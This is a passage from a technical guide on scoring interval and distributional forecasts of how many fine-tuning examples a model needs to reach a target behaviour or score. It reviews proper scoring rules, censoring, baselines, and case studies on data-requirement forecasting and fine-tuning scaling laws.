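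Ana's honest interval is still the best one to report when the scorer takes logs of the forecast and outcome. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the cost exceeds 2,000, she also thinks there is a 10% chance that its logarithm exceeds 3.30. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* that the same holds for any transformation that never reverses the order of two numbers. The scorer has to take logs before computing the score, because taking the log of the finished score shrinks the largest penalties and so rewards overconfidence.

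Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the interval score, which some people call the Winkler score, to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. In their version, higher scores are better, but most recent work uses the opposite convention, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Readers should check which convention each paper uses before comparing published scores.

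They also show with an example why one shouldn't just look for the narrowest intervals with the right coverage. They made 100,000 forecasts of a simulated process whose volatility changes over time, using several methods for 95% intervals. One method used the true 2.5% and 97.5% points at each step. Another had almost the same coverage and a smaller average width, 3.79 against 4.00, but only because it shrank its interval to a single point when the process was most unpredictable. In the form of the score used here, it did worse, at about 5.2 against 4.8 for the true intervals.

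Both methods would pass a coverage check. Allen and colleagues call such checks weak because errors in different circumstances can cancel out.

*Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) shows that, under some further desirable conditions, this formula is the only suitable one for central intervals. It also proves that, in practically relevant settings, no score makes honest reporting optimal when the forecaster is asked for the shortest interval with an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

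### Forecasts with more detail than one interval

A forecaster may want to register only a lower bound, or several intervals, or a whole probability distribution. The pinball loss scores a single quantile, which is a value that the outcome has a stated probability τ of falling below. For a forecast quantile q it is

$$L_\tau(q, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

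The two ends of an 80% interval are the 10% and 90% quantiles. Allen and colleagues show that the interval score is just the sum of the pinball losses for the two ends, multiplied by 2/a. When the outcome is 6,000, Ana's lower end has a loss of 0.148 and her upper end 0.429. Ten times the sum is 5.8, as before. (Case 6 covers quantile forecasts for language models.)

The weighted interval score combines a median m with K central intervals of different probabilities:

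$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{a_k}{2}\, S_{a_k}\right)$$

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains this score for the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected a median and 11 intervals for each forecast. If Ana adds a median of 630 and a 50% interval of 350 to 1,150, she scores 0.10 if the outcome is 600 and 0.77 if it is 6,000. These scores are on the same scale as absolute log error, under which a forecast of 630 alone would score 0.02 and 0.98. Stating her uncertainty therefore makes Ana's score slightly worse when she is nearly right and improves it when she is badly wrong.

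With many evenly spaced intervals, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

F(x) is the forecast probability that the cost will be x or less. Each value of x therefore gives a probability forecast for a yes-or-no question, and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores of all those forecasts.

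The log score is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It doesn't depend on how close the rest of the forecast was to that outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190. One had an expected value of 60, and the other had an expected value of 80 and a narrower spread. The forecast of 60 gets a slightly better log score because its wider spread left a little more probability at 190, but the forecast of 80 gets a better weighted interval score because it was closer.

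The log score is infinitely bad if the forecaster gave the outcome zero probability. A US influenza forecasting competition dealt with this by cutting scores off at −10, but the cut-off means the score is no longer proper. Among 26 models in that competition, two had fairly accurate central forecasts and good interval scores but exceptionally poor log scores, because they gave too little probability to extreme outcomes.

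| Score | What the forecaster must supply | Can taking logs change rankings? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | a median | yes |
| Pinball loss | one quantile | yes |
| Interval score | one central interval | yes |
| Weighted interval score | a median and several central intervals | yes |
| CRPS | a full distribution | yes |
| Log score | a full distribution, or a probability for each possible range | no |

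Rankings under the log score don't change because switching to logs adds the same amount to every forecaster's score for a given outcome.

For a single registered cost, one interval is probably enough, since few forecasters can say much about the exact shape of their uncertainty. The full-distribution scores are more useful when the forecast comes from a fitted model that can produce the whole distribution with no extra effort.

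### Logs or natural units

Ana and Ben's intervals show how much the choice of scale can matter. These are their interval scores with and without logs:

| Outcome | Ana, logs | Ben, logs | Ana, examples | Ben, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.0 | 6.8 | 3,600 | 6,340 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2,800 | 5,940 |
| 600 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1,800 | 5,940 |
| 6,000 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 41,800 | 5,940 |

If the model needed only 20 examples, the lower end of Ana's interval was ten times too high. She scores much worse than Ben with logs but comfortably better in natural units, because a miss of 180 examples is tiny compared with the widths of the intervals. She beats him in natural units for every outcome below 200. The most worrying result for safety is a behaviour that needs far fewer examples than forecast, and a score in natural units barely penalises that error.

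Epidemiologists have given several reasons for taking logs before scoring. An outbreak grows by multiplication, so an error in the logarithm of the case count corresponds to an error in the growth rate, which is what the forecaster is trying to get right. Logs also make the score measure relative error and keep large countries from dominating an average over many places. When they rescored European forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths this way, the rankings changed noticeably, although a forecast that combined all the models still ranked first.

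Most of this carries over to fine-tuning. If a study covers one behaviour that takes 100 examples and another that takes 50,000, the average score in natural units depends almost entirely on the second. As the previous section showed, small errors in a scaling law multiply the forecast by some factor. Taking logs also makes the scores independent of the unit, so they stay the same if every count is converted from examples to thousands of examples.

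Bracher and colleagues argue for scoring epidemic forecasts in natural units. They think forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should count as a bigger failure than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, whereas a relative measure scores the two the same. The argument is strongest when errors cost money. If a team buys training examples from experts at a fixed price each, being 2,000 examples short costs the same whether the forecast was 1,000 or 50,000.

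Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, go further and score the decision that a forecast leads to. They use the forecast to divide a fixed supply of some resource, such as ventilators, among several places. The score is the unmet need that perfect foresight would have avoided. In one of their examples, the forecast leads to a split of 10 units into 2 and 8, but the two places turn out to need 1 and 10. This leaves 2 units of need unmet, of which 1 was unavoidable, so the score is 1. Scores built from a decision's losses in this way are automatically proper. On US hospital forecasts from the Omicron wave of COVID-19, this score could give a very different ranking from the weighted interval score.

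A laboratory could do the same with a fixed budget for training examples and several behaviours to test. But this score depends mainly on relative needs. In Gerding and colleagues' example, doubling both predicted needs leaves the split and the score unchanged, so a forecaster whose predictions were all ten times too high could still score very well. That error would be acceptable for dividing a budget, but not for judging whether a model is safe to release.

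### A rule that users find easier to understand

Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, objects that proper interval scores confuse the people who use them. He was building an app that trains users to judge their own uncertainty. In his tests, users expected to gain points when their interval contained the answer and lose points when it didn't, but the sign of the standard score doesn't reliably show which happened. Under the standard rule, an outcome in the middle of the interval earns no more than one at the edge, and users who admit ignorance by giving an enormous interval get an enormous penalty.

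His alternative for quantities like costs is the "order of magnitude" rule. It widens the interval slightly, by lowering the bottom end 40% and raising the top end 40%. If the outcome falls inside the widened interval, the forecaster earns

$$10 \times \frac{4\,d_l\,d_u}{w^2} \times \frac{1}{1 + w/2}$$

points, where w is the width of the widened interval and d_l and d_u are the distances from the outcome to its lower and upper ends, all on the log scale. Because of the widening, the most anyone can earn is about 8.4 points, for a very narrow interval close to the outcome. If the outcome falls outside, the forecaster loses points in rough proportion to the distance, down to a limit of about −57.

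If the outcome is 600, Ana earns 5.9 points and Ben earns 4.6. If it is 6,000, Ana loses 1.8 points and Ben earns 1.1. These point totals are easier to read than scores of 5.8 and 2.0 on a scale where lower is better.

But the rule isn't proper, as Greenberg acknowledges. Suppose Ana's uncertainty follows a bell curve on the log scale and her honest 80% interval is 200 to 2,000. Her best strategy under this rule is to report about 150 to 3,200, which she thinks has a 91% chance of containing the outcome. She gains only about a tenth of a point on average, so a user of a training app would probably never notice. But readers of a registered forecast will take the 80% literally, so it makes more sense to practise with Greenberg's rule and score the public record with a proper one.

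### Censored outcomes

All these formulas assume that the scorer knows the outcome exactly, but the experiment may only show that the model hadn't reached the threshold with 100,000 examples.

One solution is to set a limit in advance and replace anything above it, in the forecast or the outcome, with the limit. With a limit of 100,000, the scorer treats an outcome of "not reached" as 100,000 and a forecast of "200 to not reached" as 200 to 100,000. Capping never reverses the order of two numbers, so the interval score stays proper. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, a guide that accompanies the scoringrules software library, describes the same procedure for the CRPS. The drawback is that forecasts that differ only above the limit get the same score, even if one has an upper end of 200,000 and the other 10 million.

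The limit greatly affects the score. If the model never reaches the threshold, Ana's forecast scores 18.0 with a limit of 100,000 and 5.0 with a limit of 5,000.

The same method works at the low end. If the smallest training set has 4 examples, the scorer raises any lower value to 4. This also avoids taking the logarithm of zero when the model needs no fine-tuning. The forecast probability of that result is worth scoring separately, with the Brier score.

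If the ends of an interval fall between tested sizes, the scorer can round both the ends and the outcome up to the next tested size. If the model fails with 1,600 examples and passes with 3,200, the outcome becomes 3,200. Ana's upper end of 2,000 also becomes 3,200, so her forecast counts as a hit. This is generous to her, so it's still better to use tested sizes as the ends of the interval.

The other solution is to score the probability the forecaster gave to whatever the experiment showed. The registration in the previous section gave a 5% chance that 100,000 examples would not be enough. If that happens, its log score (with the sign reversed so that lower is better) is −log₁₀ 0.05, or 1.3. A forecaster who gave it 20% would score 0.7, and one who gave it 0.1% would score 3. The scoringrules guide describes a version by Diks and colleagues that uses the probability density when the outcome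 is known exactly and the total probability of the range when it is censored.

This method can score "not reached" without treating it as a number, but it requires more from the forecaster, who has to give every possible range a probability and shouldn't give any of them zero. Capping is simpler for a single-interval forecast. If the main question is whether fine-tuning will work at all, scoring the probability is better.

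### When overestimating is worse than underestimating

On the log scale, the interval score gives the same penalty when the actual cost is a tenth of the interval's lower bound as when it is ten times the upper bound, but for dangerous behaviours, overestimating the cost is worse. An overestimate may lead a developer to release a model that almost anyone could fine-tune to cause harm, while an underestimate may lead to unnecessary precautions, which are expensive but usually easier to reverse.

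A scorer should at least report forecasts that were too high separately from those that were too low. Bracher and colleagues split the interval score into the width of the interval, a penalty for forecasts that were too high and a penalty for forecasts that were too low. Two forecasters with the same average score may differ greatly on these three components.

A forecaster can also register a lower bound, such as "there is a 90% chance that the cost is above 200 examples", and score it with the pinball loss at τ = 0.1. The loss is 0.9 if the cost turns out to be 20, which makes the bound ten times too high, and 0.1 if the cost is 2,000, which makes it ten times too low. The loss therefore penalizes overestimating nine times as heavily as underestimating by the same factor. The score is still proper, because forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting their true 10% quantile. Someone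 who thinks overestimating is 19 times as bad would ask for the 5% quantile instead.

Changing the penalties in the interval score is risky because it changes which interval gets the best expected score. If the scorer doubles the multiplier for costs below the interval from 10 to 20, the best lower end moves from the 10% quantile to the 5% quantile. The score is then proper for an 85% interval, with 5% of the probability below it and 10% above, rather than for a central 80% interval. The registration should ask for the 85% interval from the start.

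Scoring by percentage error also pushes forecasts down, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. A reader can't tell from the number how much caution the forecaster intended. A forecaster who wants to be cautious can make this much clearer by stating which quantile the number represents.

### Comparison with a baseline

An interval score of 1.8 means little without something to compare it with. The task may have been so easy that anyone could have scored 1.2, or so hard that 1.8 is impressive. The registration should therefore include a baseline, which is a simple forecast that takes no particular skill to make and has its own interval.

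For the invented example, a natural baseline is that the 70-billion-parameter model will need about as many examples as the largest model already measured, which needed 1,600. Suppose the baseline's 80% interval is 500 to 5,000. If the outcome is 600, Ana and the baseline both score 1.0, so her fitted line has not improved on the baseline. If the outcome is 300, Ana still scores 1.0 and the baseline scores 3.2.

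When there are many past results, another good baseline is the range that contained the middle 80% of them. Allen and colleagues show that the expected interval score equals the score of the best fixed interval, minus what the forecaster gains by telling low-cost cases from high-cost ones, plus what the forecaster loses through miscalibration (stated probabilities that don't match how often things happen). A forecaster who can't beat a good fixed interval either can't tell the cases apart or has lost the benefit through miscalibration.

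People often report such comparisons as a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average score to the baseline's. Wilson (2008) warns that skill scores are only asymptotically proper, meaning they reliably reward honesty only over a long record. The same outcomes determine the numerator and the denominator, so with few forecasts a forecaster can improve the expected skill score by favoring outcomes where the baseline does well and its score is small. With a short record it's better to subtract one average score from the other. The forecaster can't influence the baseline's score, so the subtraction doesn't change which forecast is best.

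The averages should be means. A median of interval scores would not reflect how large the worst misses were, and a forecaster could improve it by making every interval too narrow.

### How little a short record proves

Frontier models are few and fine-tuning them is expensive, so a forecaster may take years to collect even ten outcomes. Suppose each of the forecaster's 80% intervals has an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and the ten outcomes are independent. The expected number of hits is eight. The chance of six or fewer is about 12%, and the chance of five or fewer is about 3%. Six hits out of ten is therefore weak evidence against the forecaster. Five is fairly strong evidence, although about one in 30 good forecasters would do that badly by luck.

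It's also hard to catch an overconfident forecaster. If each interval has only a 60% chance of containing the outcome, the forecaster still has a 17% chance of getting eight or more hits out of ten. A rule that rejects anyone with five or fewer hits would catch this forecaster only 37% of the time. With 40 outcomes, rejecting anyone with 27 or fewer hits would catch this forecaster about 87% of the time and wrongly reject a good one about 4% of the time, but nobody is likely to have 40 independent results on frontier models soon.

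Interval scores use more information than counts of hits, since they depend on how narrow the intervals were and how far outcomes fell outside them. But a single bad miss can dominate a short record, so the full list of forecasts and outcomes is more informative than any average. If Ana scores 1.0 on nine forecasts and 18.0 on the tenth, her average is 2.7, and most of that comes from the tenth.

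All these calculations assume that outcomes are independent, but outcomes from the same model family are not. If a forecaster gets the slope wrong for one family, the forecasts for every large model in it will tend to miss in the same direction. In an extreme case, the ten outcomes come from two families, and the five intervals in each family either all hit, with 80% probability, or all miss. The chance of five or fewer hits is then 36% instead of 3%, because this happens whenever at least one family misses.

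Bracher and colleagues note that the usual test for comparing two forecasters has no widely accepted extension for forecasts that depend on one another across series or locations. Until there is one, a forecaster should group the results by model family, and anyone judging the record should look at the number of families before the number of forecasts.

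## Case 1: how many more images a vision model needs

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022), Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA tested how well researchers can forecast the amount of data a model needs to reach a target score. They started with a small set of labelled images and a network that fell short of the target, and asked how many more images it would need. The scaling-law studies they built on had mostly predicted the score at a given data size. Medical researchers were already using learning curves to estimate the data size needed by 2012, though *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes the accuracy of such extrapolation as variable.

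The NVIDIA group wanted to forecast how many images a model would need because ordering too many wastes money and ordering too few delays the project. Labelling 100,000 street scenes with ten cars in each can take 170 to 460 days of work. At least one of their networks started from random parameters, so strictly they forecast the data needed for training rather than fine-tuning. But the method works the same way for fine-tuning, and other researchers soon applied it there.

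### The procedure

1. Train the network on growing subsets of the images in hand and record each score. For CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 small pictures, these subsets had 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 images.
2. Fit a curve to the scores, giving each point twice the weight of the one before it.
3. Solve for the smallest number of images at which the curve reaches the target.
4. Collect that many images, retrain and measure the score.
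5. If the score is still too low, add the new point, refit the curve and repeat, for at most one, three or five rounds in total.

They compared four curves, each with three constants to fit:

| Curve | Predicted score with n images | Among the two lowest predictions (out of 21 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | $\theta_1 n^{\theta_2} + \theta_3$ | 0 |
| Logarithmic | $\theta_1 \log(n + \theta_2) + \theta_3$ | 7 |
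| Algebraic root | $\dfrac{100n}{(1+\lvert\theta_1 n\rvert^{\theta_2})^{1/\theta_2}} + \theta_3$ | 13 |
| Arctan | $\dfrac{200}{\pi}\arctan\left(\theta_1\dfrac{\pi}{2}n + \theta_2\right) + \theta_3$ | 19 |

The 21 comparisons come from seven tasks with three starting sizes each. Three tasks were image classification, on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet (about 1.28 million photographs). Two were object detection, on PASCAL VOC and nuScenes. In the other two, the network segmented driving scenes by labeling regions of an image or map.

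Retraining a network for every simulated purchase would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained on subsets up to the full dataset, joined the scores with straight lines, and read the result of each purchase off those lines. The study is therefore a backtest. The researchers also never forecast a larger model's scores from those of smaller models. When they repeated the CIFAR100 experiment with bigger networks, they fitted each network's curve to its own small runs.

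### Good accuracy forecasts, poor data forecasts

On ImageNet, one network needed about 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Curves fitted to runs with up to 600,000 images missed the accuracy at 900,000 by 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000. The largest error came from an estimate of about 590,000, a log error of −0.18.

A forecaster could have matched the error of −0.18 by guessing that the 600,000 images already in hand were enough. The network needed 300,000 more, and the forecast was for none. Log error makes a forecast look good when the forecaster has already collected most of the data, so it's worth scoring such forecasts against the guess that no more is needed.

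Starting from 125,000 images, about a tenth of the dataset, the arctan curve predicted ImageNet accuracy with a typical error of 3.2 points, while the other curves' typical errors ranged from 17 to 60. But its first estimate of the data needed for 67% accuracy was about 4.5 million images, which was five times too many, a log error of +0.70. An arctan curve levels off, so it needs an enormous number of images to reach a target just below that level. Small errors in the curve then become large errors in the estimated number of images, which is also why inverted power laws are unreliable. Someone who chose the formula by its accuracy error would have picked the arctan curve and ordered millions of unnecessary images.

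### Several rounds and a correction factor

With a single round, the power law, logarithmic and algebraic root curves underestimated the data needed on every dataset except VOC. The worst case outside CIFAR10 was the algebraic root curve on ImageNet, which left the network with 33% of the images it needed. After five rounds, the worst case was 85%.

More rounds correct a low estimate, because each purchase adds a data point closer to the target, but they can't correct a high one, because the team has already paid for the images. This is why the arctan curve gained little from extra rounds and could lead to buying five times too many images on several datasets, and more than ten times on one of the driving tasks.

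To stop the other curves from falling short, the researchers added a correction factor by aiming for a score somewhat above the real target. They set the margin at the smallest value that would have met every target on CIFAR10. With this margin and five rounds, using the three curves that had estimated too low led to collecting between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum data on the other datasets.

The correction is much less reliable in a single round. It raised the power law's lowest result from 43% to 116% of the required data on ImageNet, but from 58% to more than 20 times the required data on the nuScenes segmentation task. The margin is a fixed number of score points, and where a learning curve is nearly flat, a few points correspond to a very large number of images.

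Only the first-round estimate counts as a registered forecast. By the fifth round, the curve includes runs with nearly as many images as the model turns out to need, so the last estimate is closer to a measurement than a forecast. A developer buying images can refit the curve after each round, but someone forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet has no results to fit.

### A bracket without a probability

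Within a task, each curve tended to err in one direction. The power law usually predicted scores that were too high and so underestimated the data needed, while the arctan curve usually did the opposite. The group suggested this is because arctan and algebraic root curves must level off, while the logarithmic curve keeps rising, as a power law can. They therefore proposed using several curves together, with the lowest estimate as the best case and the highest as the worst.

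They tested this with eight curves and a single round. The true requirement fell between the lowest and highest estimates more than 80% of the time on the classification tasks, but less often on some of the segmentation tests. On nuScenes object detection, it fell between them 88%, 91% and 83% of the time when starting from 10%, 20% and 50% of the data, respectively.

The bracket is not a prediction interval, even though these figures resemble the coverage of a good 80% interval, because nobody attached a probability to it beforehand. Its coverage depends on how many curves the forecaster includes. Adding a ninth curve can widen the bracket but never narrow it, and dropping the arctan curve would often narrow it. There is also no reason to expect the outcome to be equally likely to fall above and below the bracket. Many of the outcomes are different targets on the same learning curve, so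 they are far from independent.

The brackets were also very wide. On nuScenes detection, the average bracket ran from 0.56 to 31.1 times the true requirement when the forecaster started with 10% of the data. That is a width of about 1.7 on the log scale, nearly as wide as Ben's interval of 60 to 6,000. Starting with 50% hardly narrowed the bracket, which then averaged 0.56 to 26.9 times the true requirement.

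A much simpler interval would have done better. The simulation could only use targets that the network reached within the full dataset, so a forecaster starting with 10% of it could have predicted "between one and ten times what I have now" and been right every time, with a width of 1.0. A real forecaster wouldn't know that upper limit, but 88% is still an unimpressive hit rate for an interval several times wider than the whole range of possible answers.

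A forecaster could turn the bracket into a proper interval by measuring how often it contained the true value on past tasks and registering that rate as its expected coverage for the next task. This would only work if the next task resembled the past ones.

### From a bracket to a distribution

The group's next paper, *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022), does attach probabilities to its estimates. The researchers resampled the points on the learning curve 500 times, fitted a power law to each resample and solved each fit for the amount of data needed. They then smoothed the 500 answers into a probability distribution.

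The method, called Learn-Optimize-Collect or LOC, then chooses how much to buy. If each image costs c, missing the target costs P, and F(q) is the probability that q images are enough, the best single purchase takes the total from $q_0$ to the q that minimises

$$c\,(q - q_0) + P\,(1 - F(q))$$

A buyer should keep buying images until one more costs as much as it is expected to save in penalties. The best total is then a quantile of the forecast distribution of the number of images needed. A team that accepts a 10% risk of falling short should buy up to the 90% quantile.

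With one round, LOC missed the target less often than a plain power law did on all six datasets:

| Dataset | Power law: missed target | LOC: missed target | LOC: average overspend when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56% | 4% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 99% | 37% | 49% |
| BDD100K | 77% | 12% | 203% |
| nuScenes | 95% | 52% | 16% |
| VOC | 36% | 25% | 56% |

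These are clear improvements as purchasing decisions, but the probabilities look poor. On CIFAR-10, LOC missed 60% of the targets, even though the researchers set the penalty for failure at ten million times the price of an image. At that penalty, it's worth buying another million images to remove a 10% risk of failure, and the full dataset has only 50,000. So LOC must have estimated the remaining risk as small, unless the estimated distribution had an extremely long upper tail or the optimiser stopped too early.

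Mahmood and colleagues also plotted the resampled curves against the true ones. The average curve was consistently too high, and the band containing 95% of the curves included the true curve only some of the time. The estimated distribution peaked far from the true requirement.

Resampling has two weaknesses here. All 500 fits use a power law, so their spread doesn't reflect the possibility that a power law is the wrong formula, which was the main problem in the first study. Also, the first round for CIFAR-10 has only five points, so about one resample in ten contains fewer than three different points, too few to determine a curve with three constants.

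### Fine-tuning on a handful of images

Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues at Amazon (2023) applied the same kind of forecast to fine-tuning in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* and found the opposite bias. They fine-tuned pretrained image networks on very small sets, typically one to five images per class, and forecast how many images the network would need to match the score it reached with 90% of the full dataset. On three of 16 classification datasets, the power law's estimate was more than 1,000 times too high. On a set of aircraft photographs, it was about 40 times too high on average, a log error of +1.6. It could also be far too low, as on a set of pet photographs, where it was a fifth of the number needed.

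The overestimates occur because a power law fitted to the first few images per class is too shallow. On logarithmic axes, the network's error falls slowly over those images, then more steeply along a straight line. Jain and colleagues replaced the power law with a curve that bends at first and then becomes straight, and used a model trained on other datasets' learning curves to predict where the change happens.

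The new curve reduced the average error in predicted accuracy from 9.2 points to 5.8, but some of the one-step data forecasts got worse. On a set of cassava leaf images, the accuracy error fell from 9.2 to 6.9 points, while the data estimate rose from 2.7 to about 90 times the requirement, averaged over three runs that varied widely. Capping the number of images added at each step fixed the large overestimates. The team added images only up to the dataset size at which three standard deviations of the predicted score reached 5 points, then refitted the curve, for up to five steps. With this cap, the average total was at most 2.3 times the requirement on every classification dataset. This is a good way to collect data, but it again relies on seeing results along the way.

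So we can't assume that a formula will be biased in the same direction in every setting. A correction factor learned on the NVIDIA tasks would have raised many Amazon forecasts that were already far too high. Fine-tuning a frontier model towards a behaviour it can nearly produce is probably more like the Amazon setting, since both start from a pretrained model and a few examples.

### Later tests on language models

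Several later studies moved to language tasks but went back to predicting scores instead of the amount of data needed. In *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding*, Chang, Rashid and colleagues (2023) wanted to estimate how many texts a team must label. They fitted curves to runs on 1% to 10% of the data for four text-classification tasks, and a combination of three curves predicted the accuracy from training on much larger sets to within about 0.9 points. They did not convert this into an error in the number of texts. Given the ImageNet result, a small error in accuracy is weak evidence that a forecast of the number of texts would be good. *TuneAhead* (2026) also predicts a fine-tuned model's score before the full training begins.

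Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, came closer to what a registered forecast needs. They predicted how a 1.2-billion-parameter translation model would improve with more data, using the curves of two smaller models and a few early points from the large one. Their method, a Gaussian process, gives a range for each predicted score.

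A forecaster could turn such ranges into an interval for the number of images needed to reach a threshold score. If the score never falls as images are added, the number needed is at most n exactly when the score at n meets the threshold. An 80% interval therefore runs from the number of images at which the top of the 80% score band reaches the threshold to the number at which the bottom does. If the bottom doesn't reach it within the tested range, the upper end is "not reached". Schram and colleagues evaluated their predictions as scores and losses, so how well such intervals would cover the true number is unknown. Je and Raffel did forecast the number of examples needed, for a fine-tuned language model, and Case 4 covers their method.

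## Case 2: laws that link fine-tuning data to model size

A forecast for a frontier model needs a formula that includes model size, which the curves in Case 1 do not. Several groups have fitted such formulas to fine-tuned language models since 2021. Their formulas predict loss, but each can be solved for n*, the number of examples needed to reach a target loss L*. The solutions give very different predictions of how n* changes as models grow.

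### Pretraining measured in units of data

Hernandez and colleagues expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. For each model that they pretrained on text and fine-tuned on Python, they worked out how much Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. Subtracting the fine-tuning data $D_F$ leaves the "effective data transferred":

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\,a}\,N^{\,b}$$

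N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode vocabulary and word position. For models pretrained on text, k is 19,000, a is 0.18 and b is 0.38, with data measured in characters. The formula fitted well over about four orders of magnitude in model size and three in fine-tuning data, but only when fine-tuning data was scarce. Data counts as scarce if it is at most a tenth of the amount that would bring a model to 99% of the performance it could reach with unlimited Python data. With more data than that, the formula no longer fitted well, and the smallest models did worse with pretraining than without it.

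When from-scratch models have far too little data, they reach about the same loss whatever their size. Equal $D_T$ therefore means roughly equal performance, and solving for the fine-tuning data gives

$$D_F = \left(\frac{D_T}{k\,N^{b}}\right)^{1/a} \propto N^{-b/a}$$

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters is fine-tuned on 50 million characters of Python. The formula gives a $D_T$ of about 510 million characters. A model with 1 billion parameters should reach the same $D_T$ with $10^{0.38/0.18}$, or about 129, times less fine-tuning data, which is about 390,000 characters.

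Small errors in $D_T$ matter a lot here because 1/a is 5.6. For the small model in the introduction, with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a $D_T$ of about 475 times the fine-tuning data, while the measured figure was roughly 1,000 times. An error of a factor of 2 in $D_T$, which looks minor on a logarithmic graph, becomes a factor of about 47 in the fine-tuning data needed.

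Hernandez and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pretrained on an equal mix of text and code in languages other than Python. The exponent b stayed at 0.38, and they suggest that it depends only on the architecture and the target data. But a fell to 0.096, which raises b/a from 2.1 to 4.0. A model ten times larger would then need about 9,000 times less Python, rather than 129 times less. So the pretraining mix affects how quickly the amount of Python needed falls with model size, even if it doesn't affect b.

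The paper reports a fit but does not report its error on held-out runs. Its extrapolation to a model the size of GPT-3, a hundred times larger than any the researchers trained, is explicitly speculative. They also wanted a formula for the loss itself, but their from-scratch results were too irregular to support one. A forecaster who starts from a target loss would therefore have to read the matching amount of data off measured from-scratch curves.

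### A joint law for loss

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, modelled the loss directly:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha} D^{\beta}}$$

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The researchers pretrained their own models of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them to translate English into German or Chinese and to summarise news in several languages. They compared full fine-tuning with two methods that use fewer resources and leave the original parameters unchanged. LoRA trains small matrices added to the model, and prompt tuning trains a short sequence of numbers placed before the input.

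The fit used models of up to 8 billion parameters and held out the 16-billion model and the largest datasets. Averaged over the three methods, the error on the held-out runs was 0.0048 for German, 0.018 for Chinese and 0.014 for summarisation. The 16-billion model did noticeably worse than predicted on Chinese with LoRA and prompt tuning. The team attributed this to the small number of model sizes and to unstable pretraining, since this model had already fallen short of the trend before fine-tuning.

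Solving the law for the cost gives

$$n^* = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}(L^* - E)}\right)^{1/\beta} \propto N^{-\alpha/\beta}$$

For full fine-tuning, α/β was between 2.4 and 3.5 across the three tasks. For LoRA it ranged from 3.7 to 12.4, because β was as low as 0.025. With a β that low, ten times as many examples reduce the excess loss by less than 6%, so it takes a very large amount of data to make up for a slightly smaller model.

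Zhang and colleagues solved their law for the number of examples at which two fine-tuning methods perform equally well. This number varied greatly between tasks. Each value is a single estimate from the fitted curves, and the team did not check these estimates against new runs.

### Data already learned in pretraining

A pure power law also gets the start of the curve wrong. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters on translation, summarisation and a mixture of instruction-following tasks. The training sets ran from 200 to about 1.6 million examples. On logarithmic axes, the loss fell slowly at first and then more steeply along a nearly straight line, much like the bend that Jain and colleagues found in image networks. Their law adds a term, $D_l$, for what the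 model has already learned about the task:

$$L = E + \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}}, \qquad n^* = \left(\frac{B}{L^* - E} - D_l\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the expression in brackets is zero or negative, the model meets the target with no fine-tuning. That is an advantage for safety forecasts, since neither of the earlier formulas allows a cost of zero.

The new law's typical error was 0.007 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.036 for the older law with the same number of constants. Both errors were measured on the data used for fitting. Lin and colleagues also used small subsets of the data to predict how the models would rank after training on all of it. With 1/512 of the data, the new law's predictions had an average correlation of 0.59 with the actual results, compared with 0.52 for the older law. A straight line fitted only to the points after the bend did better than either, at 0.66.

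The law has no term for model size. Lin and colleagues fitted all four constants separately for each model and left the relationship between the constants and the model's characteristics to later work. Forecasting for a larger model would require extrapolating each constant from a handful of models per family.

### Laws from 2025 and 2026

These three studies are old, and none tested a model above 16 billion parameters. Later work covers larger models, mixed datasets and repeated passes over the data.

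*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) combines effective data transferred with a power law for each domain, so that examples from one domain count as some number of examples from another. This would help a forecaster whose training set mixes the target behaviour with ordinary chat. But the method absorbs model size into a constant, so it can't produce forecasts for a larger model without further assumptions.

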